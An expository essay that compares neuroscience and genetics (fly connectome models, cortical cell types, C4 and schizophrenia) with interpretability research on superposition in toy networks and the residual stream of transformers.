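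Taken together, the versions correctly predicted whether a cell type prefers brightening or darkening for all 32 types where the answer was known. The version that did best on the task got 30 right. The ten best versions also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are selective for direction and that their main input cells are not. Some predictions were wrong, such as the sign of the Tm4 cell type's response to brief flashes.

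The 32 correct answers depended only partly on training, since networks with the fly's wiring but random values for the unknowns also predicted the preference for brightening or darkening accurately. These networks predicted direction poorly, because that required both the wiring and the training. The cell types mattered too. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged all the excitatory types into one, all the inhibitory types into another and the few mixed types into a third, the predictions became about as poor as with random values. Merging the four T4 subtypes did no harm, presumably because each cell kept its own connections, which already determine its preferred direction.

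The T4 cells that should prefer upward motion did so in only some of the 50 versions. In others, they preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task error was 5.297 for the correct group, 5.316 for the reversed group and 5.357 for the group without a preference. These differences are too small to help much in choosing between the groups. In the reversed group, Mi4 and Mi9 had also swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. Recording from one cell type would therefore have been enough to discard the wrong versions and correct the predictions for two other types.

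Work from 2026 makes this problem look more serious. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) silenced T4 and T5 in the same 50 versions. This nearly abolished the motion response in 40 of them, but more of it survived in the other ten, unlike in real flies. Dhawan also cites Karaneen and colleagues, who retrained the model and found that versions that perform well on the task do not reliably have cells that respond like the fly's. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) describes a repair that depends on cell types. It replaced the settings of the downward-preferring T4 cells in the best-scoring version with those from the runner-up, where these cells correctly preferred brightening.

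The approach also requires knowing what the circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their network on motion because decades of experiments had shown that these cells detect it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to work out function without such experiments. He inferred from the wiring that six other cell types in the optic lobe belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and that they encode the local orientation of what the fly sees. Physiologists had not yet tested this when he published it.

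Lappalainen and colleagues had to find connection strengths by training, but researchers who study artificial networks can read the strengths directly from the network. However, these researchers usually can't group neurons into a small number of types, as the fly model does with its 45,669 neurons and 64 types. The nearest equivalent is the reuse of weights across positions in image networks.

### Gene-expression types in the mouse cortex

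In the mammalian cortex, cell types are a much weaker guide to what neurons respond to, at least when researchers define them by gene expression. Bugeon, Duffield and colleagues (2022), in *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, recorded from the primary visual cortex of four mice while the animals, free to run on a ball, looked at moving stripes and natural images. They then sliced the tissue, found the recorded cells again and measured the expression of 72 genes in each. They sorted the resulting 1,090 inhibitory neurons into 5 subclasses, 11 types and 35 subtypes.

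Responses to the pictures differed significantly only between the five subclasses. For example, stripes almost always suppressed the cells of one subclass and excited most cells in the others. Bugeon and colleagues detected no further differences between types or subtypes within a subclass, though they acknowledge that they may have missed small ones. But the same statistical methods did find that subtypes differ in whether their cells are more active when the mouse is running or when it is resting and its cortex is in a slow rhythm. Even these differences seemed to follow a continuous gradient in gene expression, without sharp boundaries between subtypes.

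So the finer divisions predicted when a cell is active better than they predicted what it responds to. The study covered only inhibitory cells near the surface, and most cortical neurons are excitatory. The comparison with the fly is also unfair, because researchers defined the fly's cell types by shape and wiring. Cortical types defined by their connections might predict responses better.

Shainer, Kappel and colleagues (2025) note in *Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology* that gene expression has identified groups of neurons with a common shape and function in a small worm and among the cells that carry signals out of the retina. In the visual midbrain of the zebrafish, however, they found that neurons of the same gene-expression type differ in function and shape depending on their location.

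The fly also has neurons of this less predictable sort. Its Kenyon cells, which it needs for remembering smells, fall into five main types that anatomists can recognize in any fly. But Schlegel and colleagues describe the smell inputs to most of these cells as largely random, so knowing a Kenyon cell's type does little to predict which smells will excite it.

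## The C4 gene and schizophrenia: starting from a gene locus

Anatomists could recognize a fly's T4 cell without knowing its function, but they still had to decide which cells counted as the same type. Geneticists have less to decide, because a gene locus is a position on a chromosome, the positions come in much the same order in everyone, and a machine can read the DNA at each one. It is less clear how much knowing a locus helps explain a disorder like schizophrenia.

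Schizophrenia is a good test of starting from a gene locus because there is a lot for geneticists to find and nobody knew in advance where to look. The disorder affects thinking, perception and motivation, and usually appears in late adolescence or early adulthood. *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia* (Trubetskoy et al., 2022) puts its heritability at 60 to 80 per cent, meaning that genetic differences account for that share of the differences in people's liability to the disorder.

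### How an association study finds an address

In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare the DNA of people who have a disorder (cases) with that of people who do not (controls). They check millions of positions where people commonly differ by a single letter, to see whether either letter is more common among the cases than among the controls.

Suppose some chromosomes carry an A at one position and the rest carry a G. Everyone has two copies of the chromosome, and the A is on 50 per cent of the copies in controls and 52.4 per cent in cases. The odds of an A are then 50 to 50 in controls and 52.4 to 47.6 in cases, so the odds ratio is 1.1. *CRISPR/Cas-Based Approaches to Study Schizophrenia and Other Neurodevelopmental Disorders* gives this as the usual odds ratio for a schizophrenia variant. If the letter had nothing to do with the disorder, a study of 500 cases and 500 controls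 would still find a gap that wide by luck more than a quarter of the time. With 50,000 of each, that would almost never happen.

The usual scientific standard tolerates a false alarm in one test out of 20, so testing a million irrelevant positions would yield about 50,000 false alarms. Geneticists therefore divide that one-in-20 threshold by a million, and accept an association only if chance would produce one as strong less than five times in a hundred million.

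An association that passes this threshold marks a stretch of chromosome, which may contain dozens of genes or none. Parents pass on DNA in long pieces, so neighbouring letters tend to be inherited together, and any of them may be the one that affects the risk of schizophrenia. Most of the letters associated with schizophrenia lie outside the parts of genes that encode proteins.

Researchers can do this search without a theory of the brain or a guess about which genes are relevant. They do need a diagnosis to sort people into cases and controls, so the results depend on how the trait is defined. If psychiatrists have grouped several illnesses under one name, the study will return the loci for all of them together.

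### From chromosome 6 to C4

The strongest association between common genetic variants and schizophrenia lies on chromosome 6, in the major histocompatibility complex. This region spans several million DNA letters and is best known for its immune genes. Several groups reported the association in 2009, but its pattern did not fit any variant then known.

In *Schizophrenia risk from complex variation of complement component 4* (2016), Sekar, Bialas and colleagues suspected the C4 gene because some of the strongest genetic markers for schizophrenia lay near it. Nobody had fully described how C4 varies, and the variation goes beyond single letters of DNA. The gene comes in two versions, C4A and C4B, whose proteins are almost identical but bind to different targets. Each version can be short or long, and the long form contains a piece of DNA left by an ancient virus. A chromosome commonly carries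 one to three C4 genes in a row. On 222 chromosomes, Sekar and colleagues found 15 arrangements, four of which accounted for 90 per cent of the chromosomes.

They next examined brain tissue from 245 dead donors. People with more copies of C4A had more C4A RNA, the intermediate between gene and protein. The viral insertion further increased the proportion of C4A. These measurements let them use a person's C4 genes to estimate how much C4A that person's brain should produce.

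Nobody had counted the C4 genes of the people in existing schizophrenia studies, but those studies had already read DNA letters near the genes. Each arrangement of C4 genes tends to occur with characteristic nearby letters, so Sekar and colleagues used these letters to infer the arrangements in 28,799 cases and 35,986 controls from 22 countries.

Near C4, schizophrenia was most strongly associated with the predicted amount of C4A. Chromosomes with one short C4B gene and no C4A carried the lowest risk. Those with two long C4A genes carried 1.27 times as much, and the other two common arrangements fell in between, with risk increasing with C4A output.

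A nearby variant inherited with C4 could have produced the same result. To test this, Sekar and colleagues compared chromosomes with the same C4 arrangement but different surrounding variants. If a nearby variant were responsible, schizophrenia risk should differ among these chromosomes. Across 13 combinations of C4 arrangement and surrounding variants, risk mostly followed the C4 arrangement, although for one of the four arrangements the differences in risk came close to statistical significance.

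C4 explains only part of the signal. The same region contains a second, statistically slightly stronger association, far enough from C4 to be largely independent of it. A third lies just outside the region, near a gene for a major component of synapses.

An earlier attempt to link C4 to schizophrenia shows why the sample size mattered. In 1985, researchers compared 165 patients with 330 other people and reported a higher risk among those who lacked C4B. Two later studies did not find this, and neither did Sekar and colleagues, who studied over a hundred times as many people and linked the risk to a different version of the gene.

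### From C4 to synapses

Immunologists already knew a good deal about C4. It belongs to the complement system, a set of proteins that mark bacteria and cell debris for removal. C4 activates another protein, C3, which sticks to the target and marks it for immune cells to swallow. In the developing brain, cells called microglia use the same marks to remove surplus synapses, a process called pruning.

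This fitted Feinberg's earlier proposal that schizophrenia might result from faulty removal of synapses, which was based partly on the age at which the disorder begins. *Emerging Roles of Complement in Psychiatric Disorders* lists later observations that support it: patients have fewer of the small spines on which neurons receive signals, and their cortex thins more than usual as they mature.

Sekar and colleagues tested C4's role in pruning in young mice. They looked at the visual thalamus, a relay between the eyes and the cortex. Nerve fibres from the two eyes overlap there at first, then separate as the brain removes synapses. Mice without C4 had fewer synapses marked with C3 than their normal littermates, and their fibres overlapped more. Mice with one working copy of the gene were in between.

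This is good evidence that C4 helps to remove synapses, but much weaker evidence that C4 contributes to schizophrenia by doing so. The mice had too little C4 and pruned too little, while the hypothesis is that patients have too much C4A and prune too much. Mice also have no separate C4A and C4B. In humans, the relevant pruning would occur mainly in parts of the cortex that expanded recently in evolution, and Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that the mouse equivalents of these areas are uncertain. They did find 1.4 times as much C4A RNA in brain tissue from 35 patients as in tissue from 70 other people, and the difference shrank only slightly after they adjusted for the patients' extra gene copies. But because the tissue was collected after death, it cannot show whether C4A rose before the illness or because of it.

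Some later findings support the account. According to *Complement System in Brain Architecture and Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, patients with more C4 copies show more contraction of the neuropil, the tissue of branches and synapses between cell bodies. Another schizophrenia locus contains CSMD1, a gene whose protein seems to restrain the complement system. But according to *The complement system in neurodegenerative diseases*, it is not known how variants of CSMD1 raise the risk.

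Trubetskoy and colleagues found that the associations were concentrated in genes active in neurons, both excitatory and inhibitory, and particularly in genes involved in synapses. If excessive pruning were the main cause of schizophrenia, one might expect many risk genes to be especially active in microglia, which do the pruning, but there was little sign of this. The result does not refute the C4 account, since neurons themselves make C4 and the pruned synapses are theirs. But it makes it unlikely that most other loci act through the same mechanism.

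### How little one locus explains

Trubetskoy and colleagues found 287 loci in data from 76,755 people with schizophrenia and 243,649 without. In *Contribution of common and rare variants to schizophrenia risk*, Huang (2025) reported 461 from a more varied sample of 247,080 people of European, East Asian and South Asian ancestry, 108,154 of whom were patients. The count has risen with the number of patients, and there is no reason to think it has stopped rising.

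Finding more loci is different from explaining more of the risk. The figures from Trubetskoy and colleagues give an idea of the gap:

| Genetic influences counted | Share of the differences in liability |
|---|---|
| All inherited influences | 60–80% |
| All the common variants measured | 24% |
| A score from variants that pass a loose threshold (one in 20) | 7.3% |
| A score from variants that pass the strict threshold | 2.4% |

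So the hundreds of variants that individually pass the strict test together explain about a tenth of what all the common variants explain. Geneticists call a trait like this polygenic. *Genomic findings in schizophrenia and their implications* cites about 10,000 causal variants as a lower bound from recent estimates. C4 is the best understood of the common influences, but someone who knew everything about it would still know very little about why one person develops schizophrenia and another does not.

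Even the full scores don't predict well. In a typical European sample, a randomly chosen person with schizophrenia has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Trubetskoy and colleagues consider this insufficient for predicting diagnoses in the general population.

Most of the loci are also still known only as positions in the genome. Trubetskoy and colleagues tried to narrow 249 regions down to the DNA letters that might be responsible. They narrowed 33 regions to five or fewer letters, and nine regions to a single letter. They eventually proposed 120 genes as likely causes, but finding a likely gene only begins the kind of work that Sekar and colleagues did on C4.

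### One gene, many traits

One of the nine single letters lies in a region with 25 genes, inside ATP2A2, which encodes a pump that moves calcium within cells. Mutations in ATP2A2 cause Darier disease, a skin disorder, and researchers have also linked the gene to bipolar disorder. Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one gene influences several traits. Another example is ACE, which is among the 120 likely schizophrenia genes and encodes a protein that a major class of blood-pressure drugs targets.

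The overlap extends across the genome. Neurotorium's *Schizophrenia shares genetic variants with most other psychiatric disorders* describes a comparison of 25 brain disorders in which schizophrenia shared common genetic risk with depression, autism and anorexia, among others.

A gene can have many effects without having many functions. The calcium pump does the same thing in skin as in neurons, and C4 helps mark both bacteria and synapses for removal. The effects look unrelated in a list of diseases, but much less so once you know what the protein does.

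Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects many traits, doesn't explain why one trait can depend on thousands of genes. Perhaps such traits combine several processes, as diabetes involves blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* shows that even the blood level of a single chemical, urate, is hugely polygenic, which is a reason to doubt that combined processes are a sufficient explanation.

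In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed a different answer, the omnigenic model, which divides genes into core and peripheral genes. *Twelve years of GWAS discoveries for osteoporosis and related traits* later defined a core gene as one whose product affects the trait directly, without first changing the activity of another gene. A peripheral gene is any other gene active in the relevant cells, and it affects the trait only by altering how active the core genes are. Because genes in a cell regulate one another through dense networks, nearly every active gene has a small influence on a core gene.

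The small influences add up to more than the large ones because there are so many of them. Suppose a trait has ten core genes, each contributing one unit of variation, and 10,000 peripheral genes, each contributing a hundredth of a unit. The core genes contribute 10 units in total and the peripheral genes 100, so about nine tenths of the heritable variation comes from genes with no direct connection to the trait.

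The main objection to the omnigenic model, reported in *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction*, is that it oversimplifies complex traits and directs too much attention to the core genes. This seems fair for schizophrenia. We can name proteins that make urate or carry it out of the blood, but psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia from what people say and do, and it is hard to say which protein affects that "directly". Still, *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence*, published in 2026, calls the model "parsimonious and now well-supported", though it is discussing complex traits in general. If the model is even roughly right, many loci are real and replicate across studies but reveal little about the mechanism, because they influence the trait through almost everything else in the cell.

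### Are genes like features in superposition?

A gene with several effects resembles a polysemantic neuron, and a trait that depends on thousands of genes resembles a feature spread over many neurons. The arithmetic is similar too. Researchers calculate a person's genetic score by counting the copies of each DNA variant linked to risk (zero, one or two), multiplying each count by a weight and adding the results. Chang and Tsao used the same operation to project a face onto a cell's axis. One can therefore think of liability to schizophrenia as a direction in a space with one dimension for each of the millions of DNA letters that vary between people, and of a related disorder as another direction that partly overlaps with it.

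But geneticists know the dimensions of this space before they choose a trait to study, because each DNA letter has a fixed position where they can read it. They only have to infer the weights. A feature in a language model has no such fixed position, so interpretability researchers have to infer the direction itself.

The overlaps may also have different causes. Disorders share genes because tissues reuse the same proteins and because genes regulate one another. Nothing in the schizophrenia studies suggests that they share genes because the genome lacks space for separate ones, as a network in superposition lacks enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Pleiotropy is therefore a fair analogy for polysemanticity, which can have several causes, but a poor one for superposition.

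Strictly, the counterpart of a DNA letter is a weight, which also has a fixed position. But interpretability researchers have no population of networks to compare. An association study works because the same position on chromosome 6 can be compared across tens of thousands of people who carry different variants there. Copies of one trained network are identical, and weights at the same position in networks trained from different random starts don't correspond. Interpretability researchers can instead change a weight and observe the result, which geneticists cannot do to people. This is a far quicker way to test a candidate for the part that matters than the one Sekar and colleagues had to devise, but it requires already having a good candidate.

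## A toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions

Nobody can directly read off the features of a trained network, so it is hard to check whether it has more features than dimensions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by building small, artificial networks whose features they could choose. After training, they inspected the weights to see which features each network had kept and how it had arranged them.

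### The model

The network receives a list of n numbers, x, each of which is the value of one feature. In an image classifier the features might be fur and floppy ears, but here they are just random numbers. Each is usually zero, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The network compresses x into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct x:

h = Wx

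output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. To form h, the network multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds the results. To read a feature back, it projects h onto that feature's direction, as Chang and Tsao projected a face onto a cell's axis. It then adds a constant from b, called a bias, and applies the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

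Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − outputᵢ)², averaged over many inputs. The loss weights the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance, Iᵢ, because some features matter more than others to a real task.

A feature is sparse if it is rarely active. Many features of language must be very sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with only a modest public profile, including several members of their own team, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

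### Interference

If all the directions are at right angles, reading one feature back picks up nothing from the others. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and an active feature leaks into the readouts of the features it overlaps with. This leakage is called interference. The table WᵀW lists all the interference. The number in row i and column j is how much feature j changes the readout of feature i when feature j has a value of 1.

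For example, three features can share a flat plane if their directions point 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. If each direction has length 1, every feature leaks into the other two with a factor of −½. With no bias, the network does the following:

| Input | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
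| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the leakage is negative and the ReLU removes it. Two active features are recovered at half strength. Three cancel out, and no readout could recover them, because h is then the same as if no feature were active. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, make the same point with colours. If red, green and blue are the three directions, a dark red and a medium salmon map to the same point of the plane. If each colour may contain at most two of the three, every colour has its own point.

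This matters less when features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 0.7 per cent.

Some interference is positive. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour, which the ReLU lets through. Training makes the bias slightly negative, which cancels small values, and lengthens the directions to make up for what the bias subtracts from the true signal.

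### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, two features in one dimension, can be worked out by hand. The network stores x₁ and x₂ as a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstructs them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature is uniform on [0, 1]. Both features have importance 1.

If only x₁ is active, say at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only x₂ is active at 0.8, then h = −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8, also correct. Errors arise only when both are active. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each output is too small by 0.3. In general, each error equals the smaller input, so the total squared error is twice the square of that input.

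Both values exceed t with probability (1 − t)², so the smaller one has density 2(1 − t). Its average square is the integral of t² × 2(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 2(⅓ − ¼) = 1/6. The average error when both features are active is twice that, or ⅓. Both are active with probability p², so the expected error is p²/3.

The network can instead give the whole dimension to x₁ and always guess the mean of x₂. The expected squared error is then the variance of x₂, which is its average square minus the square of its average. The average square of an active value is ⅓, and x₂ is active with probability p, so the average square of x₂ is p/3. The average of x₂ is p/2, so the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4.

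| p | Sharing the dimension | Dropping one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

The two errors are equal when p²/3 = p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p and rearranging gives 7p/12 = ⅓, so p = 4/7. Below that value, sharing has the lower error, and at p = 0.05 its error is about a nineteenth as large. Dropping x₂ causes error whenever x₂ is active, but sharing does so only when both features are active, which is far rarer for sparse features.

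All of this depends on the ReLU. Without it, the best linear estimate of x₁ from h is half of h plus a constant, which leaves half the variance of x₁ unexplained. Half the variance of x₂ is also left unexplained. The two halves add up to p/3 − p²/4, which equals the error from dropping one feature, so sharing the dimension doesn't reduce the error. Elhage and colleagues note that, in general, a network without the ReLU never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions.

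### From ignoring a feature to sharing a dimension

Now suppose that x₂ is less important than x₁, with importance I instead of 1. Each feature accounts for half the unweighted error from sharing, so the weighted error is (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping x₂ gives a weighted error of I(p/3 − p²/4). At p = 0.05, sharing gives the lower error once I exceeds about 0.027, or roughly a thirty-seventh of the importance of x₁. Of these two options, the better one gives x₂ a weight of 0 just below that threshold and −1 just above it.

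Elhage and colleagues also found jumps like this in trained networks, and called them phase changes, by analogy with melting ice. Their calculations had compared only a few natural candidates for the weights. In a comment published alongside their work, Tom McGrath solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias. He found that the best weights change smoothly across one of the boundaries. He also found a regime that the candidates had missed, in which both features are common and important. There the best weights are about 0.71 for each feature, so h is roughly their sum and the network's output doesn't distinguish between them.

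In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions to store 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles and did not store the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them by having features share dimensions, starting with the less important features and ending with the most important.

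At much larger scale, the change looks gradual when all the features are considered together. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and the other with directions of almost zero length, even though nothing distinguished the features beforehand. Representation was therefore still nearly all or nothing for a single feature, but the share of features in the first group grew smoothly with width until that group included all of them.

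The theory predicts that this happens at a width proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number of active features. For the network's 10,000 features, that width is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Beyond it, the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important and equally sparse features to see how features share space. They calculated the fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself by dividing the squared length of its vector by the sum of all features' squared projections onto that vector's direction. Two features pointing in opposite directions get 1/(1 + 1) = ½ each.

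The fractions clustered at a few levels, each matching a regular figure, though the researchers had expected, if anything, a spread of values. Features in triangles had ⅔ of a dimension each (three features in two dimensions), those in tetrahedra ¾, those in pentagons ⅖, and those in square antiprisms, which are cubes with one face twisted, ⅜. Separate figures lay at right angles to one another, so features interfered only with others in the same figure. Several of these shapes also solve an old physics problem, how to spread mutually repelling electrons over a sphere.

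Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these figures were at least partly a quirk of the toy model. Real features are rarely independent, and the arrangements changed when the team used features that tended to occur together. The network put such features at right angles if it had room, and side by side if it did not. With still less room, it merged them and kept only their average.

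Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can help. A text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so when one feature is active, slightly activating the other is a reasonable guess. Their networks arranged features in clusters and cycles, which researchers had already seen in language models and the polygons do not explain. The shapes therefore depend on the statistics of the data, and finding no pentagons in a real network would be only weak evidence against superposition.

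### Why polysemantic neurons are not enough

In the model so far, h has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU in the hidden layer, which gives that layer a privileged basis. When features were common, many neurons represented one feature each. As the features became sparser, more neurons represented several, so superposition can make neurons polysemantic.

The reverse inference fails, as the rotated pair of features described earlier shows. In numbers, suppose two neurons, whose activations may be negative, have the values

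A = 0.71(x₁ + x₂) and B = 0.71(x₁ − x₂).

Both neurons respond to both features. But apart from rounding, 0.71(A + B) equals x₁ and 0.71(A − B) equals x₂, even when both features are active. With h = x₁ − x₂, however, the network loses information whenever both are active.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore defines superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder, meaning any procedure that estimates the features from h, can recover them all to a chosen accuracy. Rotating a layer changes what every neuron responds to but preserves the angles between directions, so it cannot create or remove superposition. The accuracy requirement excludes McGrath's confused pair, whose directions overlap completely, because no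 decoder can separate the two features. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions also requires counting the recoverable features and finding that they outnumber the dimensions.

Neurons can become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe models with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, in which two features sometimes start on the same neuron by chance and stay there through training. Finding a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is therefore weak evidence that the layer had too few neurons for its features.

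When features are in superposition, a researcher who wants to find units of analysis must look for more directions than the space has dimensions, without knowing how many there are.

### How wide a layer has to be

Whether a layer "contains" a feature depends partly on the readout used to test for it. In the two-feature example at p = 0.05, the ReLU readout explains about 97 per cent of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout explains 50 per cent. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to labelled examples. Shi and colleagues warn that a low probe score does not show that the feature is absent.

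For larger numbers of features, the width needed depends mainly on k, the number active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a single linear readout that works for every combination of up to k active features needs a width that grows almost as k². Older results show that a nonlinear procedure, which searches for the sparsest explanation of h, needs a width that grows only as k. Both widths depend on the total number of features, n, only through its logarithm, so a modest increase in width makes room for many more features.

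The k² comes from the worst case, in which all k active features leak in the same direction. If the total leakage into any readout must stay below ε even then, each feature can contribute at most ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m must be at least about (k/ε)². Garg and colleagues showed that no other arrangement does much better.

On an ordinary input, some of the leakage is positive and some negative, and most of it cancels. The total then grows only as √k, and Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that a width proportional to k log n is enough. With a million features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions as enough for a 99 per cent chance that every readout is within the tolerance. The construction that Garg and colleagues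 use to cover every combination takes about 88,000. Neither figure is the smallest possible width.

The toy model's own readout follows the same pattern. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that it can identify the active ones in almost all inputs when their number is on the order of m/log n. Their guarantee for every input covers only about √m active features. A network can perform well on average by handling typical inputs, but a proof that it will never do a certain thing must also cover the rare inputs on which the readout may fail.

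### Computing takes more room than storing

So far the network has only reconstructed its input, but real layers also combine features into new ones, such as the AND of two features, which is active only when both are. Storing F such features can take as few as about log F neurons if only a few are active at once, but Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing them takes at least about √(F log F) neurons.

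The reason is that the weights have to specify what to compute. F ANDs can be arranged in F! orders, so specifying which ANDs to compute and in what order takes at least about F log F bits. A layer of N neurons has about N² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, N² must be at least about F log F. Doubling a layer's width therefore only roughly quadruples the number of features it can compute, though it can square the number it can store.

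This limit applies to a network design that can compute any of the possible lists, depending on its weights. Shi and colleagues stress that one particular function may need less. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. To find out whether inputs 3 and 8 are both active, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Other active pairs also set off some of these neurons, but when inputs are sparse, they rarely set off enough to distort the average.

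For M inputs, there are about M²/2 pairs, but the network needs only on the order of M^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. But for a version that starts with one neuron per input feature, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor is about 25 billion when there are a million inputs.

Training can find such weights when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the trained network shared neurons between features and handled more than 20.

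Later experiments gave less clear results. Shi and colleagues describe a network of 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 features. Further work traced its advantage to a training target that accidentally mixed the inputs. Without this mixing, a network trained on squared error computed the ReLU of only half the features and ignored the rest. When researchers penalized the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight, the network shared neurons among features, using 5 to 7 for each.

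### What carries over to trained networks

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. It cannot show that a language model's features are like this, because Elhage and colleagues chose the toy model's features themselves. They made each feature a single number that was usually zero, and trained the network to reproduce all of them. A language model is trained to predict text, and merging or discarding features may help it do that. Experiments on real networks are needed to find out whether they use superposition.

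Elhage and colleagues also got their tidiest results by selection. For some of the smallest models, they trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss. Developers don't train a large language model a thousand times and pick the best, so its features might end up in a messier arrangement even if a regular one were optimal. The team expected real networks to show superposition and to mix neurons that represent one feature with neurons that represent several, but was much less sure that the geometry would carry over.

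For reverse engineering, the most important difference between the toy model and a language model is that the toy model's directions are known. Anyone can read them from the columns of W, and most of the width results also assume the directions are given. In a language model, researchers have to find them first. Shi and colleagues point out that a set of directions can reconstruct the activations accurately without being the ones that generated them.

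The idea that a feature has one direction is partly a simplification of the toy model, which uses the same column to write a feature into h and to read it out. Garg and colleagues proved that the readout can still work when a feature's reading and writing directions are almost at right angles. The readout depends on the direction for reading one feature being nearly at right angles to the directions for writing the others. If the lengths of the directions are kept close to 1, a feature's reading and writing directions have to agree closely. Otherwise, a researcher who reports finding "the" direction of a feature needs to say which of the two it is.

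## The residual stream of a language model: coordinates without meaning

The residual stream of a language model is similar to the toy model's hidden layer h, where nothing favoured one set of axes over another. In a model with 1,280 dimensions, the stream holds 1,280 numbers for each token. In theory, an individual number, such as the 17th, need not stand for anything, because rotating the stream's axes changes all 1,280 numbers but not the model's outputs.

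### Rotating the stream

Apart from normalization, a transformer interacts with the residual stream only through matrices. Some write to it, such as the embedding, which supplies each token's first vector, and the last matrix of each layer. Others read from it, such as the first matrices of each layer and the matrix that turns the final vector into a prediction. If we multiply the output of every writing matrix by a rotation R, the stream holds Rh where it used to hold h. If we also replace every reading matrix W with WR⁻¹, its output is WR⁻¹Rh = Wh, the same as before.

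For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and holds (5, 0), and a layer reads it with the weights (1, 2). The layer receives 5 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. A rotation by about 53 degrees turns the stream into (3, 4) and the weights into (−1, 2). The signal was entirely in the first coordinate and is now spread across both, but the layer still receives 3 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = 5.

Unlike the residual stream, the values of MLP neurons can't be rotated freely, because their nonlinear function acts on each number separately. If two neurons have the values (1, −1), a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the same ReLU preserves the symmetry of the residual stream, because the reading matrix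 cancels the rotation before the ReLU acts.

Normalization complicates the rotation, because the model rescales the vector to a standard size before a layer reads the stream. One common method, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. Since (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, the rotation does not change the divisor. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove that the rotated network is equivalent to the original. Another method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which is 2.5 for (5, 0) but 3.5 for (3, 4). It therefore treats the direction along which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. *SliceGPT* handles this by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

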